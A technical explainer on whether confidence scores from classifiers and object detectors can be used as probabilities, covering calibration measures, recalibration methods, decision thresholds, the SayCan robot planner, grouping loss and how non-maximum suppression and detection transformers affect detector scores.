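# Using Detector and Classifier Confidence Scores as Probabilities in AI Decisions

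## What a confidence score means and what acting on it requires

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to an output to indicate how reliable that output is. An email filter might mark a message as spam with a score of 0.97, a car's vision system might label a shape "pedestrian, 0.62", and a language model might answer a question and add that it is 90% certain. A second program, called the downstream module, often uses the score to decide whether to delete the message, brake, or look the answer up. Scores often don't match the actual probability that the output is correct, but people who build downstream modules tend to treat them as probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. For example, they may take 0.62 to mean a 62% chance that a pedestrian is there. How much harm this causes depends on what the module does with the score.

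Weather forecasters were checking stated probabilities against outcomes long before computer scientists were. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. A single dry day does not refute a forecast of 80%, so the percentage can be judged only over a long run of such forecasts.

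### From raw outputs to a score

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into scores that are positive and add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With logits of 4, 2 and 1 for pedestrian, cyclist and background, the softmax function gives scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. For a yes-or-no question, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Both formulas guarantee only that the outputs look like probabilities, because neither includes any information about how often the classifier is right.

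Accuracy does not measure whether scores can be used as probabilities, because it depends only on which class scores highest. Doubling the three logits above changes the scores to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. Pedestrian still scores highest, so accuracy is unchanged, even though the scores now imply far more certainty.

Most classifiers, however, are trained on log-loss rather than directly on accuracy. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the score given to the true class, and it is a proper scoring rule: on average, a forecaster gets the best result by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), has the same property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of an email that is spam with probability 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating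 either 0.9 or 0.5 gives a worse score of 0.25. Training a network on log-loss would therefore seem to guarantee scores that match the true probabilities.

A trained classifier's confidence scores need not be calibrated, because the guarantee of calibration applies to the whole population of inputs, while training uses a finite sample. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by scaling up the logits, which raises its scores on new inputs without a matching gain in accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration in image classifiers grew worse even as classification error fell, and that model capacity, normalization and regularization strongly affected it. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) still describes miscalibration as widespread in modern classifiers and usually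 corrected after training.

### Calibration, ranking and their measures

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s, the event occurs in a fraction s of the cases that receive that score:

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are correct. A classifier is overconfident if its scores are higher than the fraction of its outputs that are correct. With more than two classes, "calibrated" has several meanings, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that authors often check only the weakest, which considers only the winning class's score. If a planner uses a score of 0.11 for "cyclist" when another class scored higher, this check does not show whether the 0.11 is reliable.

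The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs with similar scores into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The mean Brier score over a test set measures calibration together with the ability to tell cases apart. Silva Filho and colleagues sum the Brier score over all classes, which doubles it in two-class problems. The third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

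A classifier can have a perfect AUROC and still have a high ECE. Suppose it labels ten image crops "pedestrian" with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and so on down to 0.90. The four highest-scoring crops show pedestrians, and the other six show poles and shadows. Every correctly labeled crop scores higher than every incorrectly labeled one, so AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.945 and only 40% of the labels are correct, so with all ten crops in one bin, ECE is 0.545. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same crops.

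| Scores for the ten crops | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 down to 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| 0.4 for every crop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 1 for the top four, 0 for the rest | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows the usual way to misread ECE. A forecaster who always states the base rate, which is how often the event occurs overall, gets a perfect ECE but gives the downstream module no information about any particular crop. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Giving each crop in the top row its own bin moves the ECE from 0.545 to 0.565, and on real data the change can be much larger. For both reasons, Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting a proper scoring rule alongside ECE. The Brier score, one such rule, is the sum of a calibration loss, which comes from having the wrong scale, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases that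 turn out differently. The Brier score is 0.514 in the top row, all of it calibration loss, and 0.240 in the middle row, all of it refinement loss.

That distinction matters in practice because calibration loss is comparatively easy to remove. A developer can leave the classifier unchanged and use labelled examples that it was not trained on to learn a map from its scores to better-calibrated ones. Three kinds of map are in general use.

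Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the scores closer together, which reduces overconfidence. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to minimize log-loss on validation data. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes for a given input, so it can't reduce accuracy. The 2017 study found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, was often the most effective.

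Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with a slope and an offset, σ(a·z + b), so it can correct a classifier whose scores are consistently too high or too low. Platt designed it for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are distances from a boundary, not probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that fitting the curve directly to scores between 0 and 1 will decalibrate a classifier that is already calibrated.

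Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve relating scores to probabilities. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes the method as sorting labelled examples by score and learning a step function that never decreases, merging neighbouring groups wherever the observed rate falls as the score rises. This flexibility means the method needs more data, because a step function fitted to few examples follows their random variation.

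Temperature scaling cannot fix the scores for the ten crops. Dividing a positive logit by any positive T leaves it positive, so every score stays above 0.5 even though only 40% of the labels are right. Platt scaling can move the scores below 0.5 because it also adds an offset. Isotonic regression reproduces the bottom row of the table exactly, but it is fitted to only ten examples, which is a reason to doubt the result. All these methods assume that the system will meet the same kinds of cases as those in the calibration data.

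### Sorting, thresholds and calculation

Whether a score needs any of these corrections depends on how it is used. A downstream module may sort cases by score, compare each score with a fixed threshold, or use the score in a calculation, such as multiplying it by a cost or by another score.

Sorting requires only that the scores be in the right order. A search engine that lists the documents most likely to be relevant first works just as well if every score is twice as high as it should be. Some researchers say openly that order is all they need. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of probes that assess a language model's reasoning from internal signals, reports neither ECE nor Brier score, on the grounds that any strictly increasing rescaling of the probe's output would leave every result unchanged. *SafeRestore* (2026), which decides when to apply image restoration in industrial inspection,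 also uses its fitted scores only for ordering. Both papers do this because their training procedures give the rare class extra weight so that the model does not ignore it, which shifts the scores away from the frequencies in the real population but can preserve their order.

A threshold brings the scale back in. Let p be the probability that an event is real, C_false the cost of acting when it is not, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it is. Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

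(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the rule: act if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This is a special case of the principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). For any table of costs, the principle is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, computed from the probability of each class given the example. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the threshold is 0.8.

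Braking has the opposite asymmetry. Suppose braking for nothing carries a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a real obstacle carries a loss of 50. The threshold is 1/51, or 0.0196, so the car should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above about 2%. Now suppose the detector gives a score of 0.01 in a class of situations where an obstacle is present 5% of the time. The score is below the threshold, so the car drives on. The expected loss from driving on is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, compared with 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for braking. Even though the decision rule and the assigned losses are correct, the car's expected loss is more than two and a half times what it should be.

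This error would barely change an average calibration measure. The gap between 0.01 and 0.05 adds at most 0.04 to the ECE, which many developers would accept as good calibration. A detector that gave 0.6 to events with a true rate of 0.9 would look far worse on the same measure but would cause no wrong braking decisions, since both numbers are well above the threshold of 0.0196. An error changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. When misses are very harmful, the threshold is close to zero, where a small absolute gap can be a fivefold error.

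There is a way around this. An engineer can ignore what the score claims to be, try many thresholds on recorded data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. That requires knowing the true rate only near the chosen cut-off, and for a system whose costs never change it may be quite sufficient. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains the limits of the shortcut: a classifier optimized in this fashion may be wildly unreliable at other values of its score. If the costs change, the search has to start again, whereas with calibrated scores the formula gives the new threshold at once. (A changed base rate calls for a correction as well.)

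Calculation has the strictest requirements, because it uses the score over its whole range. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes a system that uses scores for both sorting and calculation. A reviewer reads documents in order of relevance score, and the raw score is good enough for this. To decide when to stop reading, the system has to weigh the probability that the next document is relevant, and the raw score is not a probability. The procedure therefore removes differences of scale between topics, then applies isotonic regression to turn the scores into probabilities.

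Probabilities from a model sold as calibrated may still be inconsistent with one another. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) collects findings on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and whose documentation calls it calibrated. When users asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The documentation at one point showed a question that received 0.22 when the model was asked for a single probability, but 0.01 for "yes" when it was asked to choose between yes and no. In the braking example, one phrasing would trigger the brakes and the other would not. The vendor advised against expecting answers to separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities, but a downstream module that combines several answers relies on those identities.

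### A robot planner that multiplied two scores

SayCan, a robot planner from Google and Everyday Robots, is a clear historical example of calculating with scores. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in a kitchen robot meant to carry out requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?". A language model can suggest a sponge for a spill but has no information about whether one is within reach. The robot had a library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". Many of these skills had a learned value function that estimated from the camera image whether the skill would work from where the robot stood.

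At each step, SayCan computes two numbers for every skill: the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan, and the value function's estimate of success. The planner multiplies them, executes the skill with the highest product, adds it to the plan, and repeats until "done" has the highest product. The justification for multiplying is explicitly probabilistic. If the language score is the chance that a skill, once completed, advances the request, and a failed skill never advances it, then the product is proportional to the chance that trying the skill advances the request.

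This holds only if each number is a probability, and each fails to be one for a different reason. The language score measures how likely a string of words is, so it can change even when the usefulness of the skill doesn't. Ahn and colleagues report that misspellings or a mismatch between "a" and "an" in a skill's name could cause problems, and that prompts with too many examples about apples biased the scoring towards apples.

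There is more reason to treat the value function's output as a probability. It was trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so under ideal conditions the learned value equals the chance of success. In practice, the paper notes, the value functions "require calibration to be directly applied as a probability", and the researchers set the calibration parameters empirically. For picking up objects, they rescaled the range from 0.2 to 0.5 linearly to run from 0 to 1 and clipped values outside it. They based the value for navigation skills on distance. Putting an object down received a constant 1.0 because it is assumed to be always possible, and "done" received 0.1 so that the plan would end when nothing else was feasible. These are sensible engineering choices, but linear rescaling between the lowest and highest values seen does not make 0.5 mean success in half of all attempts,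 and the 0.1 for "done" does not represent a probability.

Such choices of scale can change what the robot does. Suppose skill A has a language score of 0.6 and a success estimate of 0.5, while skill B has 0.4 and 0.8. The products are 0.30 and 0.32, so the robot picks B. If both success estimates are replaced with their square roots, 0.71 and 0.89, B still has the higher estimate, and ranking the skills by feasibility alone would give the same order. But the products become 0.42 and 0.36, so the robot picks A. SayCan's own stretch can also change the choice. It turns raw pick values of 0.35 and 0.44 into 0.5 and 0.8, which lead the robot to pick B. Multiplying the language scores by the raw values instead gives 0.21 for A and 0.18 for B, so the robot would pick A.

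Even roughly scaled feasibility estimates improved SayCan's planning. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time; without the value functions, the planning rate was 67%. The rough scaling still contributed to errors. The SayCan paper attributes 35% of the errors to the feasibility estimates and the rest to the language model. On instructions that tested awareness of the robot's current situation, planning success was only 64%, and most failures were due to wrong feasibility estimates. The paper also notes that the system does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

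Later work changed the inputs more than the method. Inner Monologue, a follow-up to SayCan, fed success detectors and scene descriptions back to the language model so that the robot could notice a failed step and try again. This limits the damage from a wrong score but does not correct the score. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, trained a dedicated feasibility model and another model that estimates how much an action contributes to reaching the goal efficiently, then multiplied both scores by the language model's. Their feasibility model learns to score the action an expert took above a few alternatives, some of which come from other moments of the same expert's plan and may well have been feasible too. This is a sound way to learn to rank actions, but it does not train the model to estimate the share of attempts that succeed, so the product has the same problem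 as SayCan's, with one more factor.

### Why a calibrated score is still not the probability for one case

Even when scores match observed frequencies at every level, a score of 0.6 may not be the probability for the case at hand. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls treating it as that probability a common confusion and gives the example of a cancer-risk classifier. Of all the people who receive a score of 0.6, 60% have cancer, so the classifier is calibrated. But the group may consist of two equal halves, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. The score of 0.6 is then correct as an average but wrong for every person in the group.

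This hidden variation is called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split a classifier's expected loss into three parts. Calibration loss is the gap between the score and the average true probability among cases with that score. Grouping loss is the spread of the true probabilities around that average. Irreducible loss is the randomness that would remain even for a perfect forecaster. In the cancer example, the two-class Brier score is 0.24, with calibration loss contributing nothing, grouping loss 0.16 and irreducible loss 0.08. Two thirds of the loss is therefore grouping loss, which ECE cannot detect.

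Even a calibrated score can lead the braking car to the wrong decision. For example, a calibrated score of 0.015, below the threshold of 0.0196, might cover both clear daylight frames, which make up two thirds of the total and have a true obstacle rate of 0.005, and heavy rain frames, which have a rate of 0.035. The score matches the average rate, but in the rain the car fails to brake when it should, with an expected loss of 1.75 instead of the 0.965 from braking. Distinguishing rain from daylight requires information that the score does not contain, so temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot correct this error. Each is a function of the score alone and must treat equal scores alike.

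Grouping loss is hard to measure in practice because no one observes the true probability of a single case, only whether the event happened. Perez-Lebel and colleagues partly get around this by dividing the cases that share a score into regions of similar inputs and comparing the observed rates. If cases scored 0.7 have a rate of 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, their true probabilities must vary at least that much, and perhaps more within the regions. Using this lower bound, the researchers found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data. Calibrating separately for many subgroups reduces the problem, but guarantees for individuals are generally impossible. Conformal prediction outputs sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate, but its basic guarantee also holds only on average over cases.

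A single confidence score can be checked exactly only in a constructed setting. *Probability Contracts* (2026) presents a benchmark whose stated rules and evidence determine the correct probability of each event, so a model's reported probability can be right or wrong for a single case. No such rules are available for a car on a wet road, so its designers can test the detector's scores only against sets of frames they chose to group together.

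## An object detector's score before it reaches the planner

An object detector takes a camera image or a lidar scan, which records distances by laser, and returns a list of objects, each with a class, a box around it and a confidence score. A planner usually receives only this list, after the detector's software has discarded most of the network's output. Each processing step changes which event's probability the score could represent.

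### From network output to object list

An object detector considers many candidate locations in an image, and its classification branch computes a score per class for each. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the roadside and one candidate box scores 0.62 for "pedestrian". At this stage, 0.62 could be the probability that the location contains a pedestrian. The scores for different classes need not add up to 1. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023) point out in *Beyond Classification* that recent detectors tend to use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, because a person and a bicycle can occupy overlapping areas of an image.

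A second branch predicts the box's position, width and height. Predicted boxes almost never match the true outline exactly, so evaluators count a detection as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps a labelled object by at least a chosen amount. The 0.62 could be the probability that both conditions hold, but in many detectors the classification branch computes it without accounting for how well the box fits.

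A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeating this with the next-highest box that remains. After this step, a score of 0.62 could be the probability that the box marks a real pedestrian whom no higher-scoring box already marks, but standard NMS doesn't adjust the score to fit this new meaning.

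Finally, the software deletes all boxes that score below a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. Our pedestrian stays in the list at 0.62, while a person whose box scored 0.25 is removed. The list doesn't give the probability that someone is missing from it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) argues that recalibration can't fix this, because a detector outputs no probability that a region is empty. When it used box scores as a substitute for that probability, Platt scaling fitted to test regions of one size cut the ECE from 0.99 to 0.002, but at other sizes the error returned to roughly its uncalibrated level.

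Since missed objects have no score, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, defined calibration only for the boxes that a detector reports:

P(correct | score = p, class = y, box = r) = p

A detector is calibrated if, among all reported boxes with score p and the same class, position and size, a fraction p are correct. The fraction of reported boxes that are correct is called precision, and the detection version of expected calibration error (ECE) uses it in place of accuracy. Most researchers bin the boxes by score alone, so they test a much weaker condition than the one in the definition.

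### How much overlap counts as correct

Researchers usually measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 10 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels to the side, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.6 but wrong if it is 0.75. For boxes 100 pixels square, the same 2-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.96, which meets both requirements.

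Küppers and colleagues measured the effect on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, had a detection ECE of 0.192 at an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 0.325 at a threshold of 0.75, with the same boxes and scores in both tests. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the precision observed in its bin, reduced the error to about 0.009 at either threshold, but used a different mapping from scores to precision for each. Anyone designing a planner around the recalibrated scores therefore has to know which IoU threshold they were fitted to.

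A stricter IoU requirement can also make a detector look better calibrated. Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, tested RetinaNet on the class "person". RetinaNet is trained with focal loss, which puts less weight on easy examples and tends to produce low scores. With an NMS limit of 0.9, its detection ECE was 0.307 at a required IoU of 0.5, 0.218 at 0.6 and 0.031 at 0.75. At the looser requirements, the scores were lower than the detector's precision, and precision fell towards them as the requirement tightened.

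Popordanoska and colleagues put these variants into one definition. Let Z be the degree to which a detection is correct, computed from the overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true boxes. A detector is calibrated if the average of Z among boxes with score s equals s. A calibrated score is a probability if Z is 1 above a required overlap and 0 below it, and an expected IoU if Z is the overlap. For example, if a detector finds every pedestrian and always draws a box with an IoU of 0.6, its scores should all be 1 when the required overlap is 0.5, but 0.6 when Z is the overlap. A planner that treated that 0.6 as the chance that a pedestrian is there would be wrong, even though the detector was perfectly calibrated.

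The choice of metric matters most for very small objects, where an error of a pixel or two greatly lowers the IoU. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny-person detection in infrared drone images, replaced IoU in the calibration target with NWD, a similarity measure that is less sensitive to small shifts. This raised the target for 83.8% of matched boxes with an IoU below 0.5.

### Errors that depend on score, position and size

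Even with a fixed definition of "correct", detectors are rarely uniformly overconfident. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a lidar detector on half of the labelled car data in KITTI, a driving benchmark, and compared its scores with how often its detections were correct on the other half. The detector was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident at scores above 0.7.

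Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 needed to go down and those above 0.7 needed to go up. Temperature scaling cannot do both, because it moves all scores above 0.5 in the same direction. Consistent with this, it reduced the classification ECE from 0.109 to 0.041, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.005. The researchers also found that after the 65th pass through the training data, the error in the cars' estimated positions kept falling, but the detector's stated uncertainty about those positions tended to become less well calibrated.

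Calibration also varies with position in the image. Küppers and colleagues mapped the calibration error of another detector, R-FCN, across the frame and found that it grew towards the borders. Schwaiger and colleagues found the same pattern in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and suggested that objects cut off by the frame are harder to detect correctly. Pedestrians about to step into the road often first appear near the edge of the image, so scores can be well calibrated on average over the whole frame but poorly calibrated where a driver would be most concerned.

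Box size creates the same problem. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.6 to 100 small boxes and 100 large ones, and 40 of the small boxes and 80 of the large ones are correct. Altogether 120 of 200 are correct, or 60%, so the detector is calibrated at this score. But it is overconfident by 0.2 on small boxes and underconfident by 0.2 on large ones (an instance of grouping loss). The overall figure also depends on the mix of sizes. On a road where three quarters of the boxes with this score are small, precision would be 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 50%, even though the detector's precision on each size is unchanged.

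Recalibration can use the box as well as its score. Küppers and colleagues extended Platt scaling and similar curves to include the box's position, width and height. For SSD, a fast one-stage detector, the error with boxes binned by both size and score was 0.114 before recalibration. Histogram binning on the score alone reduced it to 0.107, while a curve that also used width and height reduced it to 0.047. When the researchers ignored size in measuring the error, the same histogram binning left an error of 0.013. Using more properties of the box requires more data. Five bins in each of five dimensions make 3,125 cells, many of them nearly empty, which is why smooth curves worked better than histograms when the researchers used every property.

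Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, showed that size bias costs detection accuracy as well. The usual accuracy measure, average precision (AP), sorts boxes by score and averages the precision reached at each correct box, with missed objects counting as zero. If P_i is the probability that the i-th box in the sorted list is correct, the outcomes are independent and there are G real objects, then

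expected AP = (1/G) × Σ_i P_i × (1 + P_1 + … + P_(i−1)) / i

Expected average precision (AP) is highest when boxes are ranked from most to least likely to be correct. Suppose there are two objects and two boxes, one correct with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. Ranking the 0.8 box first gives an expected AP of (0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8/2)/2 = 0.58, while ranking it second gives 0.48. If a detector scores a small box and a large box 0.6 each, their order is left to chance, even if one is more likely to be correct.

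The loss was real but small. The researchers split each class into three size groups and recalibrated each group separately. Plain histogram binning lowered the mAP (AP averaged over classes and overlap requirements) of CenterNet, a one-stage detector, from 40.1 to 35.7, because all boxes in a bin received the same score and could no longer be ranked against each other. When the researchers interpolated between bins and gave each bin an equal number of boxes, mAP rose to 40.4. Across nine detector configurations on COCO's test set, the change in mAP ranged from −0.1 to +0.6, with no gain for the two-stage detectors. We can infer little from these figures about the harm to a planner, because AP depends only on the order of the scores and a planner may use their values.

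### What duplicate removal does to the score

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can turn calibrated scores into overconfident ones. Suppose ten boxes each score 0.8. Eight of them lie on one pedestrian, and the other two lie on separate shadows. If every box that overlaps the pedestrian counts as correct, precision is 80% and the scores are calibrated. NMS then keeps one of the eight pedestrian boxes and both shadow boxes, so only one of the three remaining boxes is correct, but each still scores 0.8.

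Schwaiger and colleagues compared raw and filtered boxes in this way. For Faster R-CNN at a required IoU of 0.6, the detection ECE was 0.046 before NMS and 0.094 after NMS with a limit of 0.5, which reduced 37,355 boxes to 4,496. With a limit of 0.75, the ECE was 0.161. RetinaNet's scores were too low before NMS. After NMS, its scores below 0.5 were too high and those above 0.5 were too low. Recalibrating the raw boxes first did not solve the problem, because both detectors became overconfident after NMS. A developer should fit the recalibration map to the boxes that the planner will receive.

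Another option is to account for duplicates in the probability itself. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, counted only the highest-scoring box on each object as correct. For every box they found its largest overlap with any higher-scoring box, then fitted a curve that turns the score and this overlap into a probability of being correct. Likely duplicates stay in the list with very low probabilities, so NMS is no longer necessary. On a version of Faster R-CNN, this gave an mAP of 41.4 and an ECE of 0.0003. Standard NMS gave an mAP of 40.8 and an ECE of 0.078 without recalibration, which lowered the ECE to 0.002 when applied.

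Part of the difference in ECE may come from the lists, since a list full of duplicates scored near zero has many easy entries. In the same experiments, recalibrating on the score alone without NMS gave a very low ECE of 0.001, but mAP fell to 13.6. The method can also misjudge duplicates in scenes much more crowded than the ones it was fitted to, and its scores can become unreliable when the data change.

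### Detection transformers and newer measurements

Most of these measurements concern detectors designed before 2020. Many later detectors are detection transformers, a family that began with DETR, and they handle duplicates during training. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, typically several hundred. Training matches each labelled object to exactly one prediction and penalizes all the others for indicating an object.

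Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that the loss is lowest when one prediction per object carries a calibrated score and the rest score near zero, even if their boxes fit the object well. A score of 0.03 may therefore belong to an accurate box around a clearly visible pedestrian. At run time nothing identifies the calibrated predictions, so developers keep those that score above a cut-off, or the 100 with the highest scores. A cut-off of 0.3 selects the calibrated predictions in some variants, but the researchers warn that it may not in others, such as UP-DETR.

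Standard measures are of little use for choosing which predictions to keep, because average precision (AP) favours keeping all of them and expected calibration error (ECE) favours discarding nearly all. Park and colleagues propose computing calibration error per labelled object, which also penalizes the detector for objects it missed.

Newer detectors still need recalibration. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two DETR-style detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes, one from camera images and the other from lidar. They counted a box as correct if its centre was close enough to the true centre, and averaged the calibration error over classes and over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60. They fitted every recalibration map to clean data, then tested it on clean data and on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption. Their own method adds a measure of how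 similar each detection is to the training data.

| Detection ECE | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| Isotonic regression, one map for all classes | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.099 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic regression, one map per class | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| One map per class, with familiarity | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.069 |

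Under corruption, ordinary recalibration with a separate map for each class cuts the camera detector's error by more than 40% and the lidar detector's by more than two thirds. The paper describes ordinary recalibration under corruption as close to no recalibration at all, which is fair for the camera detector with a single map but not for either detector with a map per class. Familiarity adds little once each class has its own map. The lowest error is still more than twice as high under corruption for the camera, and almost four times as high for lidar. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new conditions, also reports that calibration often breaks down, and that the damage can differ by class, size and region.

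*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for some designs. The small, fast detectors of the YOLO family kept their ECE at or below 0.03 in both clear and bad weather, while DETR had the largest mismatch of the detectors tested. The YOLO result offers only limited reassurance, because ECE is an average and was also low for the nearly useless list of duplicates.

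### Comparing the repairs

Besides recalibrating, developers can try to get better scores during training. The common approach adds a penalty to the detector's usual loss, such as the average gap |p − y| between the score p and a target y for how correct the box is. With yes-or-no targets, this penalty is not a proper scoring rule. If 80% of similar boxes are correct, the average gap is 0.32 when they all score 0.8 but only 0.2 when they all score 1, so the penalty alone pushes scores towards overconfidence. Popordanoska and colleagues also prove that the terms in an earlier penalty of this kind do not consistently estimate any established calibration error, and they propose a penalty that does.

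Detectors can also be trained on soft labels, which express uncertainty about an object's class as fractions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that this consistently improved the calibration of RT-DETR, a fast detection transformer, but the gains were limited.

For some years, published comparisons favoured training-time penalties over recalibration after training. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found flaws in those comparisons. Researchers had usually measured calibration on boxes scoring above 0.3 but accuracy on the top 100 boxes per image, so the two results covered different sets of boxes. They had also tested only one recalibration method, temperature scaling, and fitted it on a different dataset from the one the detector was trained for. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on the other dataset,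 the calibration error was 0.142, worse than the 0.128 without recalibration. Fitting it on matching data reduced the error to 0.013.

Some baseline detectors were also poorly trained. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Deformable DETR had an error of 0.138 with the usual training settings, compared with 0.084 for Cal-DETR, the best training-time method. When both were trained for longer on larger images, Deformable DETR had the lower error, 0.029 compared with 0.040.

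The table shows results from a fairer comparison on COCO, with all methods applied to Deformable DETR and calibration measured on detections scoring above 0.3. Localization-aware ECE compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, so it also penalizes scores that don't reflect how well the boxes fit.

| Method | Detection ECE | Localization-aware ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
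| No calibration | 0.128 | 0.132 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR (during training) | 0.087 | 0.129 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for detection ECE | 0.009 | 0.163 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for detection ECE | 0.013 | 0.157 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for localization-aware ECE | 0.102 | 0.089 | 43.7 |

Simple recalibration clearly performs best, with almost no loss of accuracy, but only on the measure it was fitted for. Platt scaling nearly eliminates the first error but makes the second worse than with no calibration. No single score can satisfy both definitions, so a developer must first decide whether the planner needs the probability that an object is there or an estimate of how well the box fits.

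The finding held across 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated with isotonic regression. On a stricter measure that compares scores with the overlap itself, errors fell from between 0.106 and 0.344 to between 0.067 and 0.089. Platt scaling beat temperature scaling mainly because it includes an offset, which the lidar detector's scores would have needed. When conditions changed, the error fell from 0.185 to 0.100 on street scenes with added fog but rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.172, on a set of everyday photographs from a different source. Beemelmanns and colleagues also found that two training-time methods did not improve the camera detector, though both were designed for flat images and one relies on IoU, which is often close to zero for small objects in three dimensions.

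### Why a cut-off does not carry over

A score cut-off of 0.3 keeps different kinds of boxes from different detectors, because each training method spreads scores differently. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO and found that RS R-CNN had the worst detection ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at 0.3 but did worse at every other cut-off they tried. A team that replaces its detector and keeps the old cut-off may therefore change how many objects the planner receives, even if the new detector is more accurate.

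The proposed remedy is to choose a cut-off for each detector and class on validation data, by minimizing a measure that combines false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes. The measure gives missed objects and false boxes equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but wrong for a car in which a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm.

A cut-off may not carry over from one dataset to another, even for the same detector. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) used a YOLO model to find dislocations, which are line defects in crystals, in electron microscope images. Based on the validation data, low-scoring boxes seemed doubtful and worth discarding. In the images that the researchers wanted to analyse, however, most low-scoring boxes marked real but faint defects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes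 a similar criticism of driving research, including work by Kuzucu and colleagues, arguing that a cut-off tuned once on data like the training set does not guarantee any particular miss rate after the weather changes.

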